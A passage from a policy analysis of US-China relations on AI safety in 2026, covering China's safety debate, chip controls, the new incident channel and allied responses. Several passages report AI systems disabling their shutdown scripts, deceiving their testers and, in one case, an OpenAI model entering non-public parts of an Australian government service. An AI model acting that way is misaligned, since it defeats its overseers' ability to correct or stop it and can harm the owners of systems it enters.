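Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition, argues that Americans misread Chinese statements by assuming that both countries are having the same debate. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the American debate as safety versus speed, focused on what a model might do and how much testing it needs before release, and China's main debate as control versus speed. The Chinese Communist Party's most immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken its command over information, data and social order, but it also wants people and businesses to adopt AI quickly.

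Lee matches these aims to parts of the Chinese state. Chen's ministry and the Cyberspace Administration favor control. The National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the industry ministry favor speed. Both are carrying out the "AI+" plan, which is meant to raise the adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials add to the pressure for speed because they want to show that they are building computing centers and using AI.

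Neither side has much reason to want frontier developers to slow down. Chen's remedies were stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring, and more domestic technology. Lee also finds little in the Chinese military's published doctrine to suggest that it favors restraint.

A smaller group works on the dangers that worry American safety researchers. Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for risks it considers intolerable. The science ministry helped issue trial rules for ethics reviews, and Chinese academics have joined international statements on AI risk. Lee thinks this group has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

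Chinese AI developers have their own reason to put politically sensitive output ahead of extreme dangers, since such output is more likely to get them into trouble than a dangerous ability their models may have in a few years. DeepSeek reportedly does test its models for extreme dangers, without publishing the results.

The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for AI to stay under human control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) had similarly argued a year earlier that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

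Lee's account explains well why China rejects a slowdown, but it may understate how far concern about loss of control has spread. The Cyberspace Administration, which Lee places among the powerful bodies on the control side, supervises the committee that wrote about models disabling their shutdown scripts. Xi has also raised the subject himself. A party that cares so much about control has reason to fear software that evades it, whatever the party thinks of American safety researchers. Chinese officials might therefore support measures to contain AI agents and still oppose any limit on how fast Chinese companies improve their models.

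### "Fearmongering" and a "Cold War playbook"

Beijing's best-known reply to an American warning was to a company executive, not the US government. On September 14, two days after Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

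Amodei had given Chinese officials grounds for suspicion. He wanted China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China and the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Chinese officials could read this as a request to stay behind.

*Global Times* then presented President Trump, who wanted to press on with AI, as trying to keep China behind, much the same motive it gave the American who wanted to slow down. Its article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported Trump's view that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told the newspaper that Americans feared a slowdown would help China catch up, and that containing China was taking priority over safety. He also warned against using AI governance to lock in an existing lead.

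If Chinese officials think this way, they would attribute American calls for both caution and speed on AI to rivalry with China, and would learn little about the danger from either. But a state newspaper chose these experts and published their views during an argument with an American company, and officials may make finer distinctions in private.

Even so, the newspaper did not dispute the American evidence. In the same article, it reported Anthropic's four break-ins and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates a *Global Times* report from a few days earlier on three Anthropic researchers who feared that uncontrolled AI might destroy humanity within the decade. The Chinese government would not have let these reports circulate if it wanted to hide the danger from its people.

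Others in China were more open to talks. The day after the ministry's reply, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defense forum in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Wagner pointed to the new safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, hacking by frontier models and self-improving AI, all of which are close to Amodei's concerns.

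Resistance to a slowdown continued after the September summit. On December 2 Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. Gao could believe everything Amodei says about the risks and still disagree with him about the remedy.

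### What chip controls tell Beijing

American restrictions on chip sales affect how Chinese officials interpret American warnings about AI. The restrictions suggest that Washington considers AI extremely powerful, since they cost American companies sales. But they address the danger of China having the technology, not a risk that both countries share. A government would restrict chips whether it feared that AI might escape human control or simply wanted to win, so the restrictions are poor evidence of its motive.

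Chinese officials describe export controls like America's as one of the dangers of AI. In a safety framework that also covers loss of control, the standards committee wrote that certain countries were using technological monopolies and coercive measures to cut off AI supply chains, leaving others at risk of losing chips, software and services. In his fourth risk, Chen similarly accused countries with an advantage in AI of restricting technology "in the name of" national security.

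The controls also make a joint slowdown look unequal. Some analysts already regard them as a slowdown that the United States has imposed on China alone, according to The News International. If an American proposes that both countries slow down while the United States keeps the controls in place, a Chinese official may reply that China has been restrained for years and that it is America's turn.

However, Washington has applied the controls inconsistently. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's chip sales to China in April 2025, announced in July that they could resume, and in August arranged to take a share of the revenue. Chinese officials could have seen this as a friendly gesture, or they could have concluded that Washington would accept money to allow sales it had called a security threat, which would make its next security argument less convincing.

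The direction changed again in 2026. On November 19, a Commerce Department rule took effect requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been able to rent computing power from such centers to use chips they could not import. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day and afterward spoke of "joint guardrails". The timing may have been a coincidence, but Chinese officials would have had trouble missing that Washington was making it harder for Chinese companies to build AI while the two presidents discussed it as a common problem.

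The case that the United States lost credibility is stronger here than anywhere else in US-China relations on AI, because the reversals affected China directly and involved money. But Chen, the standards committee and the foreign ministry have publicly complained that the United States restricts technology, not that it keeps changing its policy. They describe US aims as consistent, which hardly fits the loosening of 2025.

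### Has American inconsistency caused the disbelief?

Beijing does not seem to take its view of AI's dangers from Washington. Chinese statements did not become more relaxed when American officials dismissed the risks and more worried when they raised them.

| Date | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The administration is promoting its plan to remove AI rules | The second national safety framework shows growing concern about loss of control |
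| July 2026 | Officials are setting up voluntary tests of hacking ability | Xi calls for measures to forestall loss of control |
| September 14, 2026 | Trump calls the existential threat a "hoax" | The third framework describes models evading shutdown |
| November 2026 | Trump opposes "robust regulation" | *Qiushi* warns of a threat to human survival |

The first row is the most informative. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found the growing concern in a framework published during Washington's most hands-off year. Four dates cannot prove much, and China updates its framework every year whatever Trump says. But the dates suggest that Chinese officials judge the danger more by research, incidents and their own advisers' views than by the current American position.

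September's replies also don't clearly show that Beijing disbelieved Washington, because the US government was hardly issuing a warning. Amodei asked for a slowdown, but Trump dismissed the danger the same weekend. Before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too. Lee observes that Trump had in effect sided with Beijing against restraint.

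Xin's remark that safety was being pushed aside comes closest to a Chinese complaint about inconsistency, but he was criticizing American priorities, not accusing Washington of breaking a promise or withdrawing a warning. Neither the Chinese officials quoted above nor the outside analysts give Trump's reversals as a reason for doubting that AI is dangerous. Sheehan, Lee and Wagner explain Chinese attitudes in other ways.

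Rivalry is the explanation with the most direct support, because Chinese officials offer it themselves, and American officials have made it easy to believe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the banks about Mythos in April. He has also said that losing the AI race to China would be the end for the United States, Sheehan told Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). The argument is that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts that any country would gain such a decisive advantage. A Chinese listener who heard both warnings could reasonably conclude that Bessent feared China at least as much as AI.

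Another reason for China to refuse is that it is well behind the United States in computing power, and a freeze would preserve the gap. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China would not put at risk after spending years catching up. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers. They expect the Americans to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security first, and hope to build on that work. Developers with this view can take the danger seriously and still not feel responsible for solving it.

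Confidence in the state also affects how Beijing receives American warnings. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, imagines officials responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. The standards committee's examples of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts suggest that at least some regulators know stopping a rogue AI might not be so simple.

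Sheehan told Thompson that many people in American AI have long expected artificial general intelligence and interpret each new incident as part of that story. China's leaders, in his account, see AI as a technology that can improve many industries, and they judge new evidence without that expectation. If he is right, a Chinese official might respond more slowly to a safety incident than an American researcher would, even if the two trusted each other completely.

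Rivalry explains why Beijing distrusts Americans. The technology gap and the drive to adopt AI explain why it refuses to slow down, and it would probably still refuse if a country it trusted made the same request. These explanations would all apply even if American policy had been steady since 2023.

The inconsistency may still have had an effect, despite the lack of evidence. In mid-September Xi was about to visit Washington, so his diplomats had good reason to criticize an American executive rather than the president. Chinese officials may discuss Trump's reversals privately. They may also see no advantage in complaining about a president who shares their dislike of a slowdown.

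But Beijing may have trusted American warnings too little for the reversals to reduce that trust much. In the earlier numerical example, a rival that suspected Washington of warning mainly to slow it down raised its estimate of the danger only from 0.30 to 0.33 after a warning. Even if that rival stopped listening altogether, the next warning would lose only that 0.03 effect on its estimate.

The greater harm may be a missed opportunity. By late 2026, Chinese regulators had written about models that deceive their testers, and the party's own journal had raised the possibility of human extinction. If American officials had given the same warnings despite their dislike of regulation, they would have had a better chance of being believed than Amodei did. Instead, Trump mocked such warnings at the UN the same month China published its framework.

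## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Both governments announced this in late September 2026, less than two weeks after Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". The talks continued through three meetings between Trump and Xi that year, which suggests that his reversals did not destroy American credibility in Beijing, but the agreements require very little of either government.

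### What Biden left behind

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that they signed an agreement on this, but the two governments only reported this affirmation in their accounts of the meeting. The understanding included no way to verify compliance. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which few generals would want to hand to a machine, and left out AI that advises commanders or controls conventional weapons.

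The Geneva talks never had a second round. Trump is only partly to blame, because the talks had been dormant for eight months when he took office, but his administration did not revive them in its first year.

In November 2025, Werbach saw the safety of frontier models as the one area of possible cooperation that had survived the change of president. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from an AI system that acts against its makers' intentions, just as Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding during the Cold War. But Werbach expected both countries to keep their ability to use AI for cyberattacks and spying, which limits how much they can tell each other.

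### Beijing in May

According to China, AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and Iran, but not AI.

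Guo could still have been right despite the omission. The White House presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, and AI talks would not have fit that message well. Trump was also undecided about AI rules at home. He postponed his executive order on May 21, two days after Guo spoke, and his administration may have been reluctant to publicize AI talks before settling its own policy.

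Specialists disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said it had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries, but Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* described the new channels as having "uncertain promise". The leaders also set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* said this left AI and export controls "outside the room". Guo gave no date, participants or agenda for the AI dialogue, and four months passed before it began.

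### New York and Washington in September

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

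Beijing's first account of the talks was much shorter. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the subject one sentence and did not mention Bessent's proposal. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said more on September 24, calling the New York meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

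These talks took place at a bad time. On September 8, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on the output of someone else's. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and Beijing called the charge "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Two days after the New York meeting, Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

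The summit went ahead anyway. On September 24 Xi urged Trump to help keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). By September 26 both governments had published statements on the outcome, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The statements are so similar that officials had probably negotiated the wording. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

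The texts differ in two details. The Americans wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November, and the Chinese wrote "in" November. The Americans also called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese called it "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. If Xi did agree, his government did not use the term the next day and was still writing "AI" in November. The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about anything on these talks that only Washington has announced.

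Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set a limit on the new arrangement, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He had taken the same position in India in February, so Chinese diplomats could hardly call it a reversal, even if they objected to it. On September 29, Beijing said it was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

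### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on November 10, before the third meeting, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the planned dialogue listed neither subject.

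Exchanging testing methods is a sensible place to start, because each side can check most of what the other shares. If American testers describe a way to find out whether a model hides its abilities, Chinese testers can check whether it works on their own models. But a good test of hacking ability also reveals to a rival what the testers know about hacking. The Brookings Institution's Kyle Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hinder even this. Washington would also have to decide how much to tell Beijing about methods it has not fully shared with the American public.

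Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It reports no remarks by Trump on AI and does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military uses of AI.

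Much of the American account came from television interviews. Trump spoke to Fox News from Shenzhen, and the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) lists super intelligence among the topics he discussed. Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

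Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An air defense system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an officer would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. He also didn't explain what human involvement means. It could require an officer to approve every strike, or only to set the system's limits beforehand.

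If both governments meant what Bessent described, they have gone well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Beijing publicly confirmed that understanding and seems not to have confirmed this one. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with Bessent's claim, but it is not an agreement about weapons. The presidents may well have said something like what Bessent described to each other without anyone writing down a rule.

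| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Summary does not mention AI | Leaders agreed to government talks on AI | Who would talk, when and about what |
| Washington, September | SI dialogue and incident channel; both sides to say "super intelligence" | AI dialogue and incident channel | What counts as an incident, and what follows an alert |
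| Shenzhen, November | Humans to be involved in military decisions; exchange on testing expected beforehand | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control | Which military decisions, and what involvement means |

It is unclear whether the two governments have held a session of the dialogue since September. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that they had not announced a separate date for the next exchange, and neither seems to have reported a separate session by early December. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the US government may count that meeting as the November exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

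### How would the incident channel work?

Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do next. Bessent's proposal in New York referred to incidents that could affect national security, and he later spoke of each government quickly reporting serious incidents involving its own models. Neither description would help an official much in deciding whether to send an alert.

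In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The danger is realistic, because in June, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there would see an American system inside their network and have to guess whether anyone had sent it.

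An alert could help, but only as far as Beijing believes it. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a government network and think an accident and an attack equally likely, and Washington then tells them it was an accident. If they believe Washington would say so after 90% of accidents and 20% of attacks, their estimate of the chance of an attack should fall from 50% to 18%. If they believe it would say the same after 60% of attacks instead of 20%, their estimate should fall only to 40%. The two governments therefore need more trust to use a channel effectively than to open one.

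Washington could make an alert more convincing by sending it before Beijing has noticed the break-in. A government that had broken in on purpose would rarely reveal it, so an early alert is believable even from a sender with a poor record.

Washington could send one, however, only after learning of the incident, and the developer would usually know before any official did. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacks a role for private companies. Until the Super Intelligence Force's planned system for receiving reports from companies is working, Washington can pass on only what its officials happen to know.

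The two countries' earlier direct lines don't inspire much confidence either. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Staff who know each other and have agreed on procedures might do better. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing recommended designated contacts, a shared way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. The governments have not announced any of these.

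### Did inconsistency hold the talks back?

American reversals have evidently not made Beijing unwilling to deal with Washington on AI, since the talks did not stall. But governments often talk to others they don't believe, and Beijing had economic reasons to keep meeting. He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI alongside tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. At the September summit, the leaders also extended a trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Refusing to discuss AI might have put the tariff cuts or the truce at risk.

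Sun offered a simpler explanation for the progress on the channel. He said an alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only an acknowledgment that both are vulnerable. The hotline Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 supports his point, since they trusted each other very little at the time. The theory of assurance games supports it too. Restraint takes trust because a government that restrains itself alone can lose a lot, whereas one that opens a line nobody uses loses almost nothing.

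Beijing also dealt mainly with Bessent, whose position changed much less than Trump's. From April to November he treated AI as dangerous while insisting that the United States should stay ahead of China. His consistency may have protected the talks from the president's changes of tone, but it also makes the talks depend on one official, and others in the administration already resent his department's role in AI policy.

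George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, saw a lack of trust as a bigger obstacle. He considered the New York meeting a success, but told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". The record so far fits that view, as neither government has announced a limit on its models, let the other inspect anything or said how it would verify Bessent's military rule. The United States might have obtained some of these measures if it had been more reliable.

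But another likely cause of the thin results is that Washington offered little in return. It kept chip controls out of the September talks and tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, so Beijing would have had little reason to make concessions even if it had trusted every American promise. Unlike Iran's negotiators in 2021 and 2022, Chinese officials have not publicly asked for a guarantee against a future president changing course. They may be less worried about American reversals than Iran was, or Washington may not yet have promised them anything on AI worth guaranteeing.

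The Biden administration is the best available comparison because its AI safety policy was much steadier. It got one round of talks and one understanding about nuclear weapons. Trump got a new dialogue and an incident channel that Beijing has confirmed, so his reversals can't have done much harm to the prospects for agreements this modest. The comparison is imperfect because AI models were far weaker in 2024 and both governments had less to be alarmed about. A steadier president might have used the greater alarm in 2026 to secure more, but he would still have had to persuade Beijing to accept safety limits from a country that was restricting its access to chips, as the United States had also done under Biden.

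## How have allies and international bodies responded?

Allies have kept worrying about AI when Washington has stopped. Many did turn away from AI safety in 2025, at about the same time as the Trump administration, though partly for their own reasons. By September 2026, more than 20 governments were calling for binding rules in the same week that Trump ridiculed AI's dangers at the UN. Some of them, most clearly France, also want to depend less on American AI. Their conduct suggests that they doubt American cooperation more than they doubt the danger.

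### Did allies copy Washington in 2025?

In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) contrasts the statement with the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. NATO moved in the same direction with a 2025 plan for adopting new technology faster, which accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks".

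Kraus considers the change of administration a major cause. Trump had imposed tariffs on allies, twice paused military support for Ukraine and talked of annexing Canada and Greenland, so leaders who wanted calmer relations had reason to avoid quarrelling with him over AI as well.

Some of Europe's shift away from AI regulation began before Trump returned to office. France had proposed extending the EU's planned AI law to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of such models should regulate themselves. By then the French company Mistral had raised €105 million to build them. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that the cost of complying with the law "could kill Mistral".

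Governments also continued some cooperation on AI risk. Britain's testing institute signed a memorandum with Canada's, and Britain held its first AI dialogue with China. The United States stayed in the international network of testing institutes, alongside eight other countries and the EU, although the network dropped "safety" from its name. The German Marshall Fund described a European perception that the United States had fully retreated from AI safety, a perception it considered exaggerated.

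Many allies became more insistent about AI's risks after Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" in September 2026, which suggests they had not mainly been copying Washington when they said less about those risks in 2025. A better explanation is that they wanted AI's economic benefits anyway, and American pressure gave them another reason to be quiet about the risks.

### The European Union's AI Act

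The EU has gone furthest in regulating frontier models without the United States. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025 and cover American companies that sell in Europe, regardless of US policy.

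The EU has been less firm about other parts of its AI policy. In early 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It said the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

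Kraus reports that the administration lobbied against efforts to implement the AI Act. In February 2025, Trump also ordered plans for tariffs and other measures against other governments' policies, such as digital services taxes, that harm American companies. European officials considering a strict reading of the act would have had to weigh the possible cost to exporters.

Europe's worries about competitiveness predate Trump's election in November 2024, however. That September, a report to the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed EU technology rules for holding back innovation. France had also questioned the liability directive before the election. American pressure may have affected the timing or made European opponents of the rules bolder, but they would probably have sought a delay under any American president.

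The proposed delay applied to particular uses of AI, and the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models kept their original start date. The delay is therefore poor evidence that European governments had stopped believing frontier AI was dangerous.

The German Marshall Fund advised Europeans to stop using the label "AI safety" with American officials and to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety instead. It also recommended closer ties with state governments. California and New York require large frontier developers to publish their safety practices, and California also requires them to report critical safety incidents. Following this advice would let Europeans hedge against the White House while staying engaged with the United States, although Trump's December 2025 order threatens some state AI laws.

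### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on American companies for early access to their models, so American unreliability can affect it directly. Kelly (2026) reported on September 9 in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones.

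The White House's role became public on September 24, two days after Trump and Burnham met at the UN, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made the request to let American agencies review new models first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision. By then, British testers had gone without normal access for at least 32 days, counting from Kelly's article. That is almost twice the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted from Politico's report.

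The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. This explanation implies that officials took the hacking threat seriously, since they would have had little reason to secure American systems first if they thought it was exaggerated. The request therefore made the US look like a less reliable partner but, if anything, more sincere in its fears about hacking.

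It also put British defenders behind American ones. A model that can find flaws in American government software can find them in the same software in Britain, where officials would learn of them later. Security specialists had made a similar complaint about the export controls in June, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, as iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

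An American official told Politico that the US had followed the same policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Kelly's report. American agencies may always have received models first, but early enough for the British institute to see them before release too. If so, the US had not changed its policy, but this was the first time the policy had kept the institute from getting early access to an Anthropic model.

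The Telegraph attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The White House did not immediately comment. The Reuters report in The Straits Times interpreted the change as a softer American position on international safety work, and noted that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

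British ministers did not become more deferential in return. On October 12, less than two weeks after Trump praised self-policing, Narayan was due to argue in London that the leading developers needed stronger security and could not be left to regulate themselves.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30 Burnham made control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency, which follows the American one. He wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report.

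The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for the agreement:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness:** Developers share what they know about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

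Burnham's plan has more in common with the White House Accord than the two leaders' speeches suggest. The accord's signers also promised working controls and outside checks, but they agreed to send the auditors' findings to their own boards, whereas Burnham wants developers to inform governments and the public. An American official could accept most of the compact's aims and still reject it because of that disclosure requirement or because it comes from an international body.

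The American government's alarm about AI had little influence on Burnham's. In their November letter to him, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes that passage and some of the letter's evidence, including that OpenAI had valued its AI research agents' use in September at roughly twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. British officials were evidently willing to use information from American companies even while the American president was dismissing the larger danger.

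A recent cyberattack had also made the subject more urgent. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, had taken some services offline after the attack, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled. Britain's budget provided another £500 million for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

Burnham offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries. This could give governments without their own testers an alternative to American assessments, though Britain did not present the offer that way. Britain also cannot promise independence from Washington, because the White House had just shown that it could interrupt the institute's access to unreleased models.

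The compact has its own weaknesses. Burnham himself said that waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow, Reuters reported in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also wants international principles to come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A skeptical American could reply that Britain should first apply these principles to companies at home.

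The first test will be the G20 summit, which the United States is hosting in Miami in mid-December. Burnham's office said the institute would publish proposed international standards for discussion before then. American officials argued against new AI regulators at a G20 meeting in September, so Britain will present its standards to a host that has already objected to one way of enforcing them.

### France's plan for shared open models

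At the UN on September 22, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a more direct way to reduce dependence on the United States, urging countries to pool money and computing power to build frontier open models together. He said nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, which AFP took to mean the United States and China, according to 정 (2026) in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, a report for a South Korean news site.

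An open model would protect its users from the kind of cutoff that Anthropic's foreign customers suffered in June. Once a foreign government has a copy of the weights, Washington cannot end its access by writing to a company. But the foreign government would still need chips to run the model, and American companies design many of the best ones.

Macron argued that countries should be able to audit AI models themselves rather than rely on a few private companies, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. He also said that France intended to compete in developing frontier models.

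These aims partly conflict, because once a model is released openly, nobody can recall it or ensure that its safeguards stay in place. If the partners built a model as capable as Mythos, they would have to decide whether to publish something Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. A shared model that only member governments could run would avoid part of this problem, but it would not be open in the usual sense.

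Macron's proposal is the clearest case of hedging among the allies, because he openly gave dependence as the reason. It is much weaker evidence that Trump's reversals on AI caused the hedging. Macron objected to China's power as well as America's, and he has supported French technology companies since his election in 2017. The June export controls made his argument more persuasive, but France would still have relied on foreign models if American policy had been steady. Macron was also asking others to join, and proposing the plan in a speech is much easier than providing the computing power it would require.

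### The UN and the leaders' appeal

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks and effects, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which governments discuss rules. Neither body can impose rules. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

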